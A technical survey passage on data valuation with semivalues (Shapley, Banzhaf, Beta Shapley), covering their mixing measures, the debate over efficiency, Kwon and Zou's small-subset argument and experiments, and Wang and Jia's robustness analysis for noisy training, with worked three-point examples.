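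The other proof uses a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. For a fixed point i, each subset that i joins can be written as a sequence, with a 1 for every other possible point that is in the subset and a 0 for every one that isn't. The semivalue determines the probability of every finite pattern of ones and zeros, consistency ensures that these probabilities agree with one another, and symmetry ensures that they don't depend on the order of the points. De Finetti showed that any infinite random sequence with these properties behaves as if someone had picked a coin of unknown bias and tossed it repeatedly. The distribution of the bias is the mixing measure. The theorem can fail for finite sequences. For example, if a sequence has two entries and exactly one is 1, with either position equally likely, the order doesn't matter, but no coin, even one picked at random, guarantees exactly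 one head in two tosses.

### The members compared

The best-known semivalues have simple mixing measures. In the table below, B is the beta function, which makes the weights sum to 1.

| Semivalue | How t is drawn | Weight q_s on size s |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | uniformly from 0 to 1 | 1/n |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | C(n−1, s) / 2^(n−1) |
| Weighted Banzhaf | always p | C(n−1, s) p^s (1−p)^(n−1−s) |
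| Beta(α,β) | density proportional to t^(β−1) (1−t)^(α−1) | C(n−1, s) B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α,β) |
| Leave-one-out | always 1 | 1 for s = n−1, otherwise 0 |

Kwon and Zou reverse the usual order of the beta distribution's two parameters, so a large α moves t towards 0 and favours small subsets. Game theorists call weighted Banzhaf values binomial semivalues, a name that appears in *The Prediction value* (2013).

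Applied to the three-point example, these rules disagree about which point is worth most:

| Semivalue | q_0, q_1, q_2 | Point a (and b) | Point c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 23.33 | 13.33 | 60 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 14.17 | 11.67 | 40 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 13.75 | 11.25 | 38.75 |
| Beta(1,4) | 1/15, 4/15, 10/15 | 5.33 | 10.33 | 21 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

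Only the Shapley values add up to 40, the utility of the full set. The copies rank above c in the first three rows and below it in the last two.

The arrival times show where a and c switch order. If a arrives at time t, the chance that neither b nor c is there is (1−t)², and a adds 30. The chance that only c is there is t(1−t), and a adds 25. If b is already there, a adds nothing. On average, a adds 30(1−t)² + 25t(1−t), and c adds 10 + 5(1−t)². The difference is 15 − 25t, so a is ahead when the average of t is below 0.6 and behind when it is above. The average is 0.2 for Beta(4,1) and 0.8 for Beta(1,4). It is 1/2 for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, so both put a ahead of c by 2.5 points. In most games the difference isn't linear in t, so the ranking depends on the whole mixing measure, not only its average.

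Arrival times also explain the totals. Let every point be present with probability t, and let t rise from 0 to 1. The expected utility then rises from zero to U(N), at a rate equal to the sum of the points' expected contributions on arrival at t. The Shapley value weights all arrival times equally, so its total is U(N). Beta(4,1) gives more weight to early arrivals. In the example, the first points bring most of the accuracy, so Beta(4,1) counts this early rise several times over and its total is 60.

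Dubey and colleagues showed that in any game where more data never hurts, the values add up to at most U(N) multiplied by the highest density of the mixing measure, and no smaller multiple holds for every game. The density of Beta(4,1) peaks at 4, at t = 0, so its values never total more than four times U(N). The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out put all the probability on a single t, so they have no density and no such limit. The largest possible total grows roughly with the square root of n for the Banzhaf value and in proportion to n for leave-one-out.

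### Giving up symmetry as well

Semivalues treat all points alike. Weber studied a wider class, probabilistic values, in which each player can have a separate set of weights, and the weights can depend on which players are in a subset as well as its size. The weights only have to be non-negative and sum to 1 for each player. According to *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, Weber characterised the class without symmetry, using linearity, positivity (a player who never lowers any coalition's worth doesn't get a negative value) and the dummy axiom.

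Weber interprets the weights as a player's beliefs. A coalition forms gradually, and at some point its members invite player i to join. The weight on each coalition is the probability i assigns to being invited by that coalition. If the owner of b knows that the buyer already has a, the owner puts all the weight on {a} and {a, c}, and b is worth nothing. The owner of a, who knows nothing about what the buyer has, might reasonably use the Shapley weights and value a at 14.17. Both values are sound given what each owner knows, but they need not add up to any particular total.

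Some probabilistic values are still efficient. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) cites Weber's proof that the efficient ones are exactly the random-order values. A random-order value averages a player's marginal contributions over joining orders, as the Shapley value does, but the orders can have unequal probabilities. One example is the rule that averages only over the orders in which a comes before its copy b.

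Recent machine-learning papers use the term "probabilistic value" more loosely. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) defines probabilistic values with weights that depend only on subset size, which makes them semivalues.

### Does data valuation need efficiency?

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning. Multiplying all the Shapley values by the same positive number changes their total but not their order, and the order is enough to find bad data. They add that requiring the values to sum to the total utility may not be sensible or even verifiable. Wang and Jia argue similarly and add that accuracy usually has no direct connection with money.

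A ranking doesn't need values that add up to a fixed total. But the multiplication example shows less than it may seem to. Multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number keeps the ranking, while moving to another semivalue can change it, as it does for a and c. Giving up efficiency removes the reason for weighting every subset size equally but gives no reason to prefer any other weights, so that choice needs a separate argument. Kwon and Zou favour small subsets because contributions to large ones are mostly noise, and Wang and Jia favour the Banzhaf weights because they make rankings more stable when training is random.

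Li and colleagues use an earlier result that separates a semivalue's ranking of the points from its total. Suppose we approximate the utility of a subset by a baseline plus a fixed amount for each point in it, and choose these numbers to fit the utilities of all subsets except the empty and full ones as closely as possible. If the fit gives each subset size the right weight, the fitted amounts differ from the semivalues by the same constant for every point, so they rank the points identically. For the Shapley value in the example, all six subsets count equally. The best fit has a baseline of 13.33, an amount of 12.5 for each copy and 10 for c, and adding 1.67 to each amount gives the Shapley values. Someone who needs only a ranking can ignore the constant, which only adjusts the total, but the weights in the fit do affect the ranking.

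Efficiency matters when the values set payments, because a buyer has a fixed sum to hand out. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the other semivalues as "of limited use as fair cost sharing values", since they violate efficiency. Recent payment schemes are still designed to satisfy it. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies ways to split a budget among contributors and shows that payments in proportion to Shapley values use up the budget exactly. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) deals with federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Its scheme keeps the sum of the parties' values equal to the total utility, apart from a small approximation error. If every member of a group appears to be sabotaging the model, the scheme moves that group's share to the other groups so that the total stays the same.

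One compromise is to compute whichever semivalue ranks best and then adjust its values to add up to the required total. The Beta(4,1) values in the example total 60. Multiplying them by 2/3 gives 15.56 to each copy and 8.89 to c, while subtracting 6.67 from each gives 16.67 to each copy and 6.67 to c. Both sets total 40, and no semivalue axiom favours either. Subtraction breaks the dummy axiom, because a blank record would owe money. Multiplication breaks linearity, as Jia and colleagues proved for leave-one-out and as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes for the Banzhaf index.

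Weber's deeper objection to rescaling is that it combines beliefs that can't all be true. Under the Banzhaf value every player expects to arrive in the middle, so Weber compares dividing by the sum of the values to adding apples and oranges. An example from voting shows how strange the outcome can be. Three shareholders hold 40%, 30% and 20% of the votes, a very large number of small shareholders hold the other 10%, and a proposal needs 55%. Under the rescaled Banzhaf value, the small shareholders together have almost all the influence. If the largest shareholder buys a tiny number of votes from them, the three large holders have all the influence, in the proportions 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the largest shareholder instead gives the small shareholders a tiny number of votes, the three large holders again have all the influence, now with a third each.

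The jump occurs because, at exactly 40%, the second and third shareholders together need half of the small votes to win. Each small shareholder expects the others to cast about that many, so each has a fair chance of tipping the result. That chance shrinks as the number of small shareholders grows, but the sum of their chances grows without limit and far exceeds the large holders' chances. Away from that exact split, the sum falls to almost nothing. Weber links such jumps to mixing measures whose density is unbounded or doesn't exist. Beta(4,1), whose density never exceeds 4, should therefore be safer to rescale than the Banzhaf value. A data market could face the same problem if the data come from a few large suppliers and many small ones, and the buyer pays only for a model that passes an accuracy target.

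Efficiency also has a practical advantage, because the sum of the values is known without estimating it. Witter and colleagues point out that regression-based methods use this sum to estimate Shapley values. For most other semivalues, these methods must estimate the sum too, which adds another source of error.

Someone who needs both a ranking and a payment can use a different semivalue for each, since every semivalue is a weighted average of the same contributions. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values sources of training data for language models. Its method for reconstructing the utilities works for any semivalue without extra training runs, but its experiments use only the Shapley value because it satisfies efficiency.

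## Beta Shapley and the case for small subsets

Kwon and Zou argue for favouring small subsets because contributions to them separate good data points from bad more reliably than contributions to large subsets do. On this view, the Shapley value mixes reliable figures with unreliable ones by weighting all subset sizes equally.

### Signal and noise

Adding one example can greatly change a classifier trained on five pictures but hardly changes one trained on ten thousand. For a utility based on log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answers, Kwon and Zou state that a single point's effect on a subset of size s shrinks at least as fast as 1/s². Measurements suggest a slower decline. In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) estimated what each of 1,000 film reviews added to logistic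 regressions trained on random subsets of 100 to 1,000 others. For most reviews, the average contribution followed a curve h/s^r, with h and r specific to each review. The exponent r often lay between 1 and 1.5. When r is 1.5, making the subset ten times larger cuts the average contribution to about a thirtieth.

This average contribution is the signal, and the noise is how much D_s(i) varies with the rest of the dataset. Kwon and Zou keep point i fixed and imagine redrawing the other n − 1 points from the same population. The signal-to-noise ratio is the absolute value of the mean of D_s(i) across these draws, divided by the standard deviation. This noise comes from sampling the data, so it is present even when training is deterministic, whereas the Banzhaf value is motivated by randomness in training.

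Kwon and Zou's theorem gives the variance of D_s(i) when n is large:

variance of D_s(i) ≈ (s + 1)² ζ / n

Here ζ measures how much the identity of one member of the subset affects what i is expected to add. The factor (s + 1)² reflects the overlap between large subsets. D_s(i) averages over a huge number of subsets, but averaging removes little noise when the subsets share most of their members. In a dataset of 200 points, two random subsets of five rarely share a point, while two random subsets of 150 share about 113, so i's contributions to them rise and fall together. Kwon and Zou conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio should fall with subset size, since the signal shrinks while the variance includes a factor that grows with the square of the size.

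The theorem, however, covers only subset sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of n, which is about 22 for 500 points, so it gives no information about most of the sizes that the Shapley value counts. It also assumes that the variance of a single contribution stays within a fixed multiple of (s + 1)ζ, which Kwon and Zou could check only by simulation. ζ also depends on s, and if it shrinks fast enough as s grows, the variance falls instead of growing.

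This happens in a simple case. Suppose the data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is the average of its training numbers, and its utility is minus the squared distance between that average and 0. Point i is an outlier with the value 3, and there are 199 other points. The formulas for averages give these results:

| Size of the subset joined | Average of D_s(i) | Standard deviation | Ratio |
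|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.189 | 0.059 | 3.2 |
| 50 | −0.0027 | 0.0082 | 0.33 |

The noise falls to about a seventh of its earlier value, but the signal falls to a seventieth, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops tenfold. Kwon and Zou's conclusion is right in this case, even though the variance does not grow.

For real models and larger subsets, only plots support the claim. Kwon and Zou simulated a regression and a classification problem with 500 points each, and the ratio generally fell as the subsets grew. It also fell on four real datasets. They then took 200 points, flipped 10% of the labels, and compared the average contributions of mislabeled and correct points at each subset size. The gap was wide for small subsets. For subsets larger than about 150 points, the two groups' confidence bands overlapped in all four datasets in the main comparison, and in some of the other datasets the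 mislabeled points had the higher average contribution.

This kind of noise doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to know what each record contributes to its own fixed dataset. The other records won't be drawn again, so the hospital can treat D_s(i) as an exact number. But a label is wrong whatever other examples are in the dataset, so a score that changes with the draw is a poor guide for finding wrong labels. The argument for small subsets is therefore stronger for detecting errors than for dividing credit within one dataset.

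Estimating the values from sampled subsets adds a separate source of noise. Covert and colleagues found that a data point's contribution varies most across samples when the subsets are small. Averaging over many samples reduces this variation, but each sample requires training a model.

### From a beta density to weights

Kwon and Zou chose the beta distribution as their mixing measure for convenience, and no axiom requires it. Computing each weight involves an integral over the mixing measure, which has a simple closed form for the beta distribution.

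Under any mixing measure, q_s is the average of C(n−1, s) t^s (1−t)^(n−1−s) over t. For Beta(α,β), t has the density t^(β−1) (1−t)^(α−1) / B(α,β), where B(x,y) is the integral of t^(x−1) (1−t)^(y−1) from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and integrating over t gives q_s = C(n−1, s) × B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α,β).

The beta function satisfies B(x+1, y) = B(x, y) × x/(x+y). Applying this repeatedly turns the ratio into ordinary products:

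q_s = C(n−1, s) × [β(β+1)…(β+s−1)] × [α(α+1)…(α+n−s−2)] / [(α+β)(α+β+1)…(α+β+n−2)]

The first bracket has s factors, the second has n − 1 − s, and a bracket with no factors equals 1. For three points and Beta(4,1), the denominator is 5 × 6 = 30, and the weights are:

- q_0 = 1 × (4 × 5) / 30 = 2/3
- q_1 = 2 × 1 × 4 / 30 = 4/15
- q_2 = 1 × (1 × 2) / 30 = 1/15

When α and β are whole numbers, drawing balls from an urn gives the same weights. The urn starts with α white balls and β black balls, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing exactly s black balls in n − 1 draws is q_s. For example, with four white balls and one black, the chance that the first two draws are both white is 4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3.

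For large datasets the products and the number of subsets become enormous, so it is easier to compute each weight from the one before. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives such a recurrence for the weight on a single subset. Multiplying by the number of subsets gives

q_s = q_(s−1) × (n−s)(s−1+β) / [s(n−1−s+α)]

Starting from 2/3, this yields 4/15 and then 1/15 for the three-point case.

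The average value of t is β/(α+β), so a point joins (n−1)β/(α+β) others on average. With 200 points, that is about 12 for Beta(16,1), 40 for Beta(4,1) and 100 for the Shapley value. Subsets of fewer than 20 points receive 80% of the weight under Beta(16,1), 34% under Beta(4,1) and 10% under the Shapley value. Raising β shifts weight toward larger subsets, and Beta(1,β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows.

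*FW-Shapley* (2025), which presents a fast way to estimate these values, notes that users normally fix either α or β at 1 and that very large settings skew the weights too far to be useful. Fixing one parameter at 1 excludes settings where α and β are equal and large, which keep t close to 1/2 and make the weights approach those of the Banzhaf value. Kwon and Zou tested only (16,1), (4,1), (1,1), (1,4) and (1,16), none of which favours the middle sizes.

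### What Kwon and Zou found

Their main experiments used 15 classification datasets, one synthetic and 14 real. From each they took 200 training points, 200 validation points to compute the utility, and 1,000 test points. The utility was the accuracy of a logistic regression model. They flipped 10% of the labels in both the training and the validation data, and repeated everything 50 times.

To detect wrong labels without assuming how many there were, they split the values into a high and a low cluster and flagged every point at or below the average of the low cluster. The F1 score combines the share of flagged points that had wrong labels with the share of wrong labels that the method caught. In a second test, they drew 50 of the 200 points at random, giving points with higher values a higher chance and points with negative values no chance, and trained a classifier on the sample.

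| Weighting | Average size of the subset joined | F1 for wrong labels | Accuracy after training on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO-First | 1 | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 12 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 40 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 100 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 159 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | | | 0.722 |

The large differences are at the bottom of the table. Giving most of the weight to large subsets ruins performance on both tasks, and training on points that leave-one-out favours is much worse than training on random ones. Moving from equal weights to favouring small subsets helps far less. In detection, Beta(16,1) gains an average of 0.047 over Data Shapley, and almost half of that comes from two datasets, Fraud and Apsfail. The two methods tied on the CIFAR10 images, and Data Shapley was slightly ahead on Pol. In the subsampling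 test the gain is less than one percentage point, and part of every method's advantage over random choice there probably comes from avoiding points with flipped labels.

LOO-First, the extreme case, counts only what a point adds to a single other point. It was better than Data Shapley at finding wrong labels but worse than Beta(16,1). Kwon and Zou explain that it fell short of Beta(16,1) because training often fails on so few examples. Their best setting therefore favored small subsets, but not only the smallest.

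They also tried adding the highest-valued points first, starting from ten random points, and Beta(16,1) improved the model fastest. When they instead removed the lowest-valued points first from the full dataset, Data Shapley did slightly better than the rest. They attribute this to removal starting from the full set, where contributions to large subsets matter more. Experiments with a support vector machine gave similar overall results.

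Random label flips are easy to detect, so a test on real mistakes matters more. Earlier researchers had estimated that 5.85% of the test images in CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, have wrong labels. Kwon and Zou took the ten pairs of categories that people confuse most and looked for the errors within each pair. Beta(16,1) had the highest average F1 of the data values, at only 0.225. On three pairs of tree species with the most errors, it scored 0.307, against 0.273 for a specialised method that flags labels that look doubtful given the model's predictions. That method was a strong competitor because it came from the group that had identified the CIFAR100 errors. With scores this low, a person would still have to check the flagged images.

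Li and Yu retested Beta Shapley in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023). They used larger training sets, usually 1,000 points, flipped 20% of the labels and flagged the lowest-valued fifth as mislabeled. Beta(16,1) beat the Shapley value on 19 of 20 datasets, with an average F1 of about 0.47 against 0.35. On the remaining dataset and one of the 19, both of which used a neural network, the two methods were practically level and neither did much better than chance.

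Li and Yu's results for weighted Banzhaf values also support small subsets. In these values, every other point is present with a fixed probability p, which they varied in steps of 0.05. For finding wrong labels, p = 0.05 was best on 13 of the 20 datasets. With 1,000 points, a point then joins about 50 others on average, close to the average of 59 for Beta(16,1). Setting p to 0, which counts only what a point adds to the empty set, was never best. Li and Yu picked the best p after seeing the scores, so the winning scores are somewhat inflated. They also used a different sampling method for each kind of value, so the comparison partly reflects how well each method estimates its value from the same number of trained models.

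### Choosing α and β

Kwon and Zou's theory does not determine which α and β to use. They prove that drawing training points with probabilities proportional to the size of their Beta Shapley values gives an estimator with the smallest possible variance as the dataset grows. Here the values measure each point's effect on the fitted parameters instead of on accuracy. The formal version holds for every α and every β of at least 1, so it gives no reason to prefer Beta(16,1) to the Shapley value or Beta(1,16). They suggest that the speed of convergence may differ between settings and could guide the choice, but they don't know that speed. They leave the best weighting as an open question that may depend on the task and the data.

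The right choice of α depends on the number of training points, because a fixed α favours subsets that are a fixed fraction of the dataset. Beta(16,1) joins a point to about 12 others when there are 200 points and to almost 6,000 others when there are 100,000. In the example with averages, the subset size at which signal and noise are equal grows only with the square root of n, from about 16 for 200 points to about 370 for 100,000. An α that keeps subsets within the reliable range on a small dataset can therefore take them far outside it on a large one. Raising α as the dataset grows would fix this but break the consistency axiom.

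A point's value in small subsets can also differ from its value in large ones. Covert and colleagues found that the exponent r varies between points, so some points are valuable in small subsets but lose their value quickly as the subset grows, while others lose it slowly. Suppose one point's average contribution is 1/s^1.5 and another's is 0.1/s. The first is worth more in subsets of fewer than 100 points and the second in larger ones. Someone who already has 10,000 examples gains ten times as much from the second, yet a weighting concentrated on subsets of a dozen points ranks the first higher, which would be wrong for this person even without noise.

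Other tasks can call for other weights. In *WeightedSHAP* (2022), Kwon and Zou applied semivalues to a model's input features and found that contributions to large subsets can be preferable there because those contributions contain the signal. They note that the preference for small subsets comes from label errors and doesn't automatically apply to other tasks.

The evidence for favoring small subsets is mixed when the goal is to choose training data. Tian and colleagues tried several semivalues within a selection method that combines the values for separate test examples. The Shapley value did best overall. Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) did well when the method kept only a small share of the data, but fell behind as the share grew. Beta(1,4) and Beta(1,16) tended to be worse at every share, even the large ones where one might expect them to do well. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is because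 points that help large subsets can be poor choices early on, and because contributions to large subsets may be noisier. The second reason agrees with Kwon and Zou.

Weighting small subsets heavily also makes the result depend on how the analyst scores models that barely work. A classifier needs examples of at least two classes, so the analyst must choose a utility for subsets that contain only one. These include every one-point subset and, when two classes are equally common, a quarter of three-point subsets. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* treats the handling of small subsets as one of three modelling choices that could change a group's total payout. The choice should matter more under Beta(16,1) than under the Shapley value. With 200 points, Beta(16,1) puts 7.4% of its weight on the empty set, compared with 0.5% for the Shapley value.

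The most direct way to pick a weighting is to try several and keep the one that works best. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, recommend this because no weighting works best everywhere. Their method uses D_s(i), the average utility of subsets of size s + 1 that contain i, minus the average utility of subsets of size s that don't. These averages don't depend on the weights, so one batch of trained models can be used to estimate every semivalue, and trying new values of α and β takes only simple arithmetic. When α and β are both at least 1, the number of models needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than n.

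Another approach derives the weights from the data. Li and Yu's 2023 method estimates how randomness in training affects the utility of subsets, then computes the p whose weighted Banzhaf value is most stable. This shifts weight away from the subset sizes where the utility is noisiest. On two small problems with ten training points each, it gave p = 0.53, and the resulting values were the most stable of those tested. But the method optimizes only for stability, and Li and Yu warn that the most stable weighting on a dataset was not the best one for finding its wrong labels. Small values of p, far from 0.53, usually worked best for that.

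Covert and colleagues avoid choosing a single weighting when the task is to add data. For each point, they fit the curve h/s^r to as few as 100 sampled contributions and use it to predict how much the point would add at the user's dataset size s. This replaces the choice of α and β with an assumption about the shape of the curve, and the curve fits less well where contributions are close to zero.

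Trying several weightings requires a way to tell which one works. For label errors, the user can flip some labels on purpose and see which weighting finds them. For training on a subset, the user can compare test accuracy. For payments to contributors, no experiment on the model can show which weighting is right. In the three-point example, Beta(4,1) pays each copy more than c, and Beta(1,4) pays each copy less.

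## The Banzhaf value and noisy training

Kwon and Zou tested Beta Shapley on models whose training is deterministic, so a given subset always had the same utility. But training a neural network twice on the same examples usually produces two models with different accuracies, and any semivalue calculated from those accuracies changes too. Wang and Jia looked for the semivalue whose rankings are least affected by this noise and found that it was the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power.

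### A measure of voting power

The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose introduced the Banzhaf value in 1946, in an article on majority voting. The lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965, and the sociologist James Coleman did so again in 1971. In a voting game, a group has utility 1 if its members can pass a proposal and 0 if they can't. A voter's Banzhaf value is the share of groups of other voters that can't pass a proposal on their own but can if this voter joins.

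Suppose three council members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two members can pass it, so each is decisive when exactly one of the others is in favour, which happens in two of the four ways the others can vote. All three therefore have a Banzhaf value of 1/2, although one has only 2% of the votes. According to Zhang and colleagues, analysts have used the value to study voting in the Council of the European Union.

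For training data, the Banzhaf value is the plain average of a point's marginal contributions over all subsets that lack it:

value of i = [sum of U(S with i) − U(S) over all subsets S without i] / 2^(n−1)

In the three-point example, point a's four contributions of 30, 0, 25 and 0 average 13.75.

The Banzhaf value counts every subset equally, so each subset size gets weight in proportion to the number of subsets of that size. Most subsets contain about half of the other points. With 1,001 points, about 95% of the weight falls on sizes between 469 and 531, while the Shapley value gives those sizes about 6%. With 200 points, the Banzhaf value puts practically no weight on subsets of fewer than 20 points, while Beta(16,1) gives them 80% of the weight.

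Zhang and colleagues show one effect of this on a small two-dimensional dataset, using a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest points. They added a cluster of points with random labels, far from the test points. The added points all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the Banzhaf values of the original points did not change. The total Shapley value of the original points fell by over 25%. A distant point affects the vote only when fewer than five nearer points are present. With 100 nearer points, the chance of this is 5/101, or about 5%, under the Shapley weights, and far below one in a trillion under the Banzhaf weights.

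### Merging two players

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, but it satisfies a narrower condition called 2-efficiency. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* explains that if two players merge, so that they join a subset together or not at all, 2-efficiency requires the merged player's value to equal the sum of their separate values. In the example, the Banzhaf values of a and c add up to 25. If a hospital owns both records and enters them as one player, that player adds 40 to the empty set and 10 to {b}, an average of 25. The Shapley values of a and c add up to 25.83, but the merged player's Shapley value is 25, so the hospital would gain slightly by entering the records separately.

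The Banzhaf values of i and j always add up to the value of the player formed by merging them. The two can join any subset S that contains neither of them in two orders, and in each order their contributions add up to the change from U(S) to U(S with i and j). The four contributions therefore total twice what the merged player adds to S. Each has half the weight of the merged player's contribution, because merging halves the number of subsets.

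No other semivalue is 2-efficient. Game theorists usually credit this characterization to Ehud Lehrer, who published an axiomatization of the Banzhaf value in 1988. The mixing measure, under which every other point is present with a randomly drawn probability t, gives a short proof:

- In a game with utility 1 only when both i and j are present, the value of i is the average of t, and so is the value of j. Merged, they are worth 1. The average of t must therefore be 1/2.
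- If the game also requires a third point k, then i and j are each worth the average of t². Merged, they need only k and are worth 1/2. The average of t² must therefore be 1/4.
- Since 1/4 is the square of 1/2, t has no variance. It always equals 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf value.

Witter and colleagues suggest that 2-efficiency may be desirable when players interact non-linearly. However, it preserves only the merging pair's total value. When a and b merge, c's Banzhaf value rises from 11.25 to 12.5, although c's owner has done nothing.

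### Rankings that change from run to run

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random settings and processes the examples in small random batches. Wang and Jia measured how much this randomness affects data values, using 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They gave 10% of the images wrong labels. For each method, they sampled 50,000 subsets and trained a small network on each subset five times, with different random seeds, to get five versions of every value. They compared the values of 20 images, five of them mislabeled.

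The rank correlation between runs is 1 when two runs order the images identically and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It averaged about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. With leave-one-out and the Shapley value, the scores of mislabeled and clean images overlapped heavily. Across the whole dataset, fewer than 10% of the points these two methods ranked at the top stayed there in all five runs, whatever fraction Wang and Jia counted as the top.

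These correlations depend on the estimators as well as the weightings, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, and the estimators' effect is probably large. Their Shapley estimator adds points one at a time in random orders, so 50,000 subsets cover only about 25 orders of 2,000 points, and each point's value averages about 25 contributions. Their Banzhaf estimator reuses every trained model for every point. If the training errors are independent, the noise in a Banzhaf estimate is about a thirtieth of that in a Shapley estimate. The five runs also used the same subsets, so a high correlation shows that the ranking is repeatable but doesn't show that it is close to the exact one.

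Using more test examples would not remove the noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the noise as an error added to each model output, and notes that these errors are correlated because the same training run is used for all the test examples.

Wang and Jia therefore redefine U(S) as the average accuracy over all the models that training on S might produce. This removes the randomness from the definition, but estimating the average accurately requires training many models on each subset. With only one or a few runs per subset, the estimate of U is noisy, so the analyst needs a semivalue robust to the noise.

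### The safety margin

Wang and Jia measure tolerance by how much error it takes to reverse the order of two points. For points i and j, each subset S that contains neither of them gives one comparison, U(S with i) − U(S with j). With n points there are 2^(n−2) such comparisons. The difference between the semivalues of i and j is a weighted average of these comparisons. When S has s points, the weight is p_s + p_(s+1), where p_s is the weight that the semivalue gives to each single subset of size s.

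Two points can be so alike that a tiny error reverses them under any rule. To exclude such cases, Wang and Jia consider only pairs that are clearly distinguishable, meaning that i is ahead of j by at least a threshold τ on average at every subset size. They then treat the 2^n utilities as one long list of numbers and measure an error by the Euclidean distance between the true list and the noisy one. The safety margin is the smallest distance that can reverse a distinguishable pair, for any utility function. It has a simple form:

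safety margin = τ / √(sum of the squared weights on the comparisons)

For the three rules, this gives:

| Semivalue | Safety margin | With 10 points | With 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n−1) / √(sum of 1/C(n−2, s) for s from 0 to n−2) | 5.8τ | 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2−1) | 16τ | 512τ |

Leave-one-out relies on a single comparison, the full set without j against the full set without i, so an error of τ there is enough to reverse the order of i and j. With ten points, the Banzhaf value spreads its weight equally over 256 comparisons. The smallest error that reverses the order shifts all 256 by τ, a Euclidean distance of √256 × τ = 16τ. The Shapley value weights the same 256 comparisons unequally. The comparison with no other points and the one with all eight others each have a weight of 1/9, while each of the 70 comparisons with four others has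 a weight of 1/630. An error concentrated on the two comparisons with the largest weights therefore has a large effect for its size.

Equal weights do best because the weights always add up to 1, which makes the sum of their squares smallest when they are all equal. Some weightings that treat odd and even subset sizes differently also make all the comparisons equal, but Wang and Jia dismiss them because nobody has a reason to weight data that way. The consistency axiom, which says that adding a blank record must not change the value of any other record, also rules them out when there are at least four data points.

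Wang and Jia's proof contains a small mistake. Each comparison involves two utilities, and an error can be split between them, so the true margins are smaller by a factor of √2. With ten points they are about 0.7τ, 4.1τ and 11.3τ. The ratios between the rules don't change.

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of data points, but so does the total error. If every utility is off by about σ, the total error, measured as a distance, is about σ × 2^(n/2), or 32σ for ten points. Dividing the corrected margin by 2^(n/2) gives the typical error per utility that a rule can always withstand. For the Banzhaf value this is about 0.35τ at any dataset size. For the Shapley value it is 0.13τ with ten points and 0.009τ with twenty.

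### What the guarantee leaves out

The condition for distinguishable pairs is strict. In the example, a scores 15 more than c when each stands alone, but {b, c} scores 10 more than {a, b}. The order of a and c depends on the subset size, so the safety margin does not apply to this pair. Semivalues have no negative weights, so they all rank any distinguishable pair in the same order. The theorem therefore compares how well semivalues protect the rankings they share, and it does not help decide which semivalue is right when their rankings differ.

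The margin also assumes the least favourable case, a gap of exactly τ at every subset size. Real gaps between good and bad points are often much wider in small subsets, as Kwon and Zou found with mislabeled data. The Banzhaf value averages out the noise well but gives those wide gaps almost no weight.

The main objection is that the guarantee covers the worst possible errors, as if an adversary had chosen them to reverse the order of a particular pair, whereas the errors from ordinary training are random. Wang and Jia chose the worst case partly because real training noise is hard to analyze. Even for a linear regression with one parameter and a random starting point, the accuracy scores follow a distribution with no tractable formula, and a full analysis would need the noise for every subset. Errors can also come from faulty hardware, software bugs or deliberate tampering. But Wang and Jia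 concede that the assumption may be too strong when the source of the noise is known, and they leave the analysis of real training noise to future work.

Part of the result carries over to random noise. If the errors in the utilities are independent and equally large, the noise in the difference between two values depends on the same sum of squared weights. With ten points and errors of standard deviation σ, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ for leave-one-out, 0.24σ for the Shapley value and 0.09σ for the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia tested this case on ten artificial points, for which they could compute exact values. They added independent random errors to the utilities, and the Banzhaf ranking was the most stable. The objection is therefore strongest when the noise varies with subset size or is correlated between subsets.

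Wang and Jia tested noise from actual training on 200 points from the CPU dataset and 500 CIFAR10 images. They reduced the noise in steps by averaging more training runs per subset, and compared each ranking with one based on 50 runs. The Banzhaf value gave the most stable rankings, and its lead was larger when there was more noise. These results also depend partly on the estimators, since Wang and Jia sampled only 2,000 subsets for each rule.

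### Thirteen datasets

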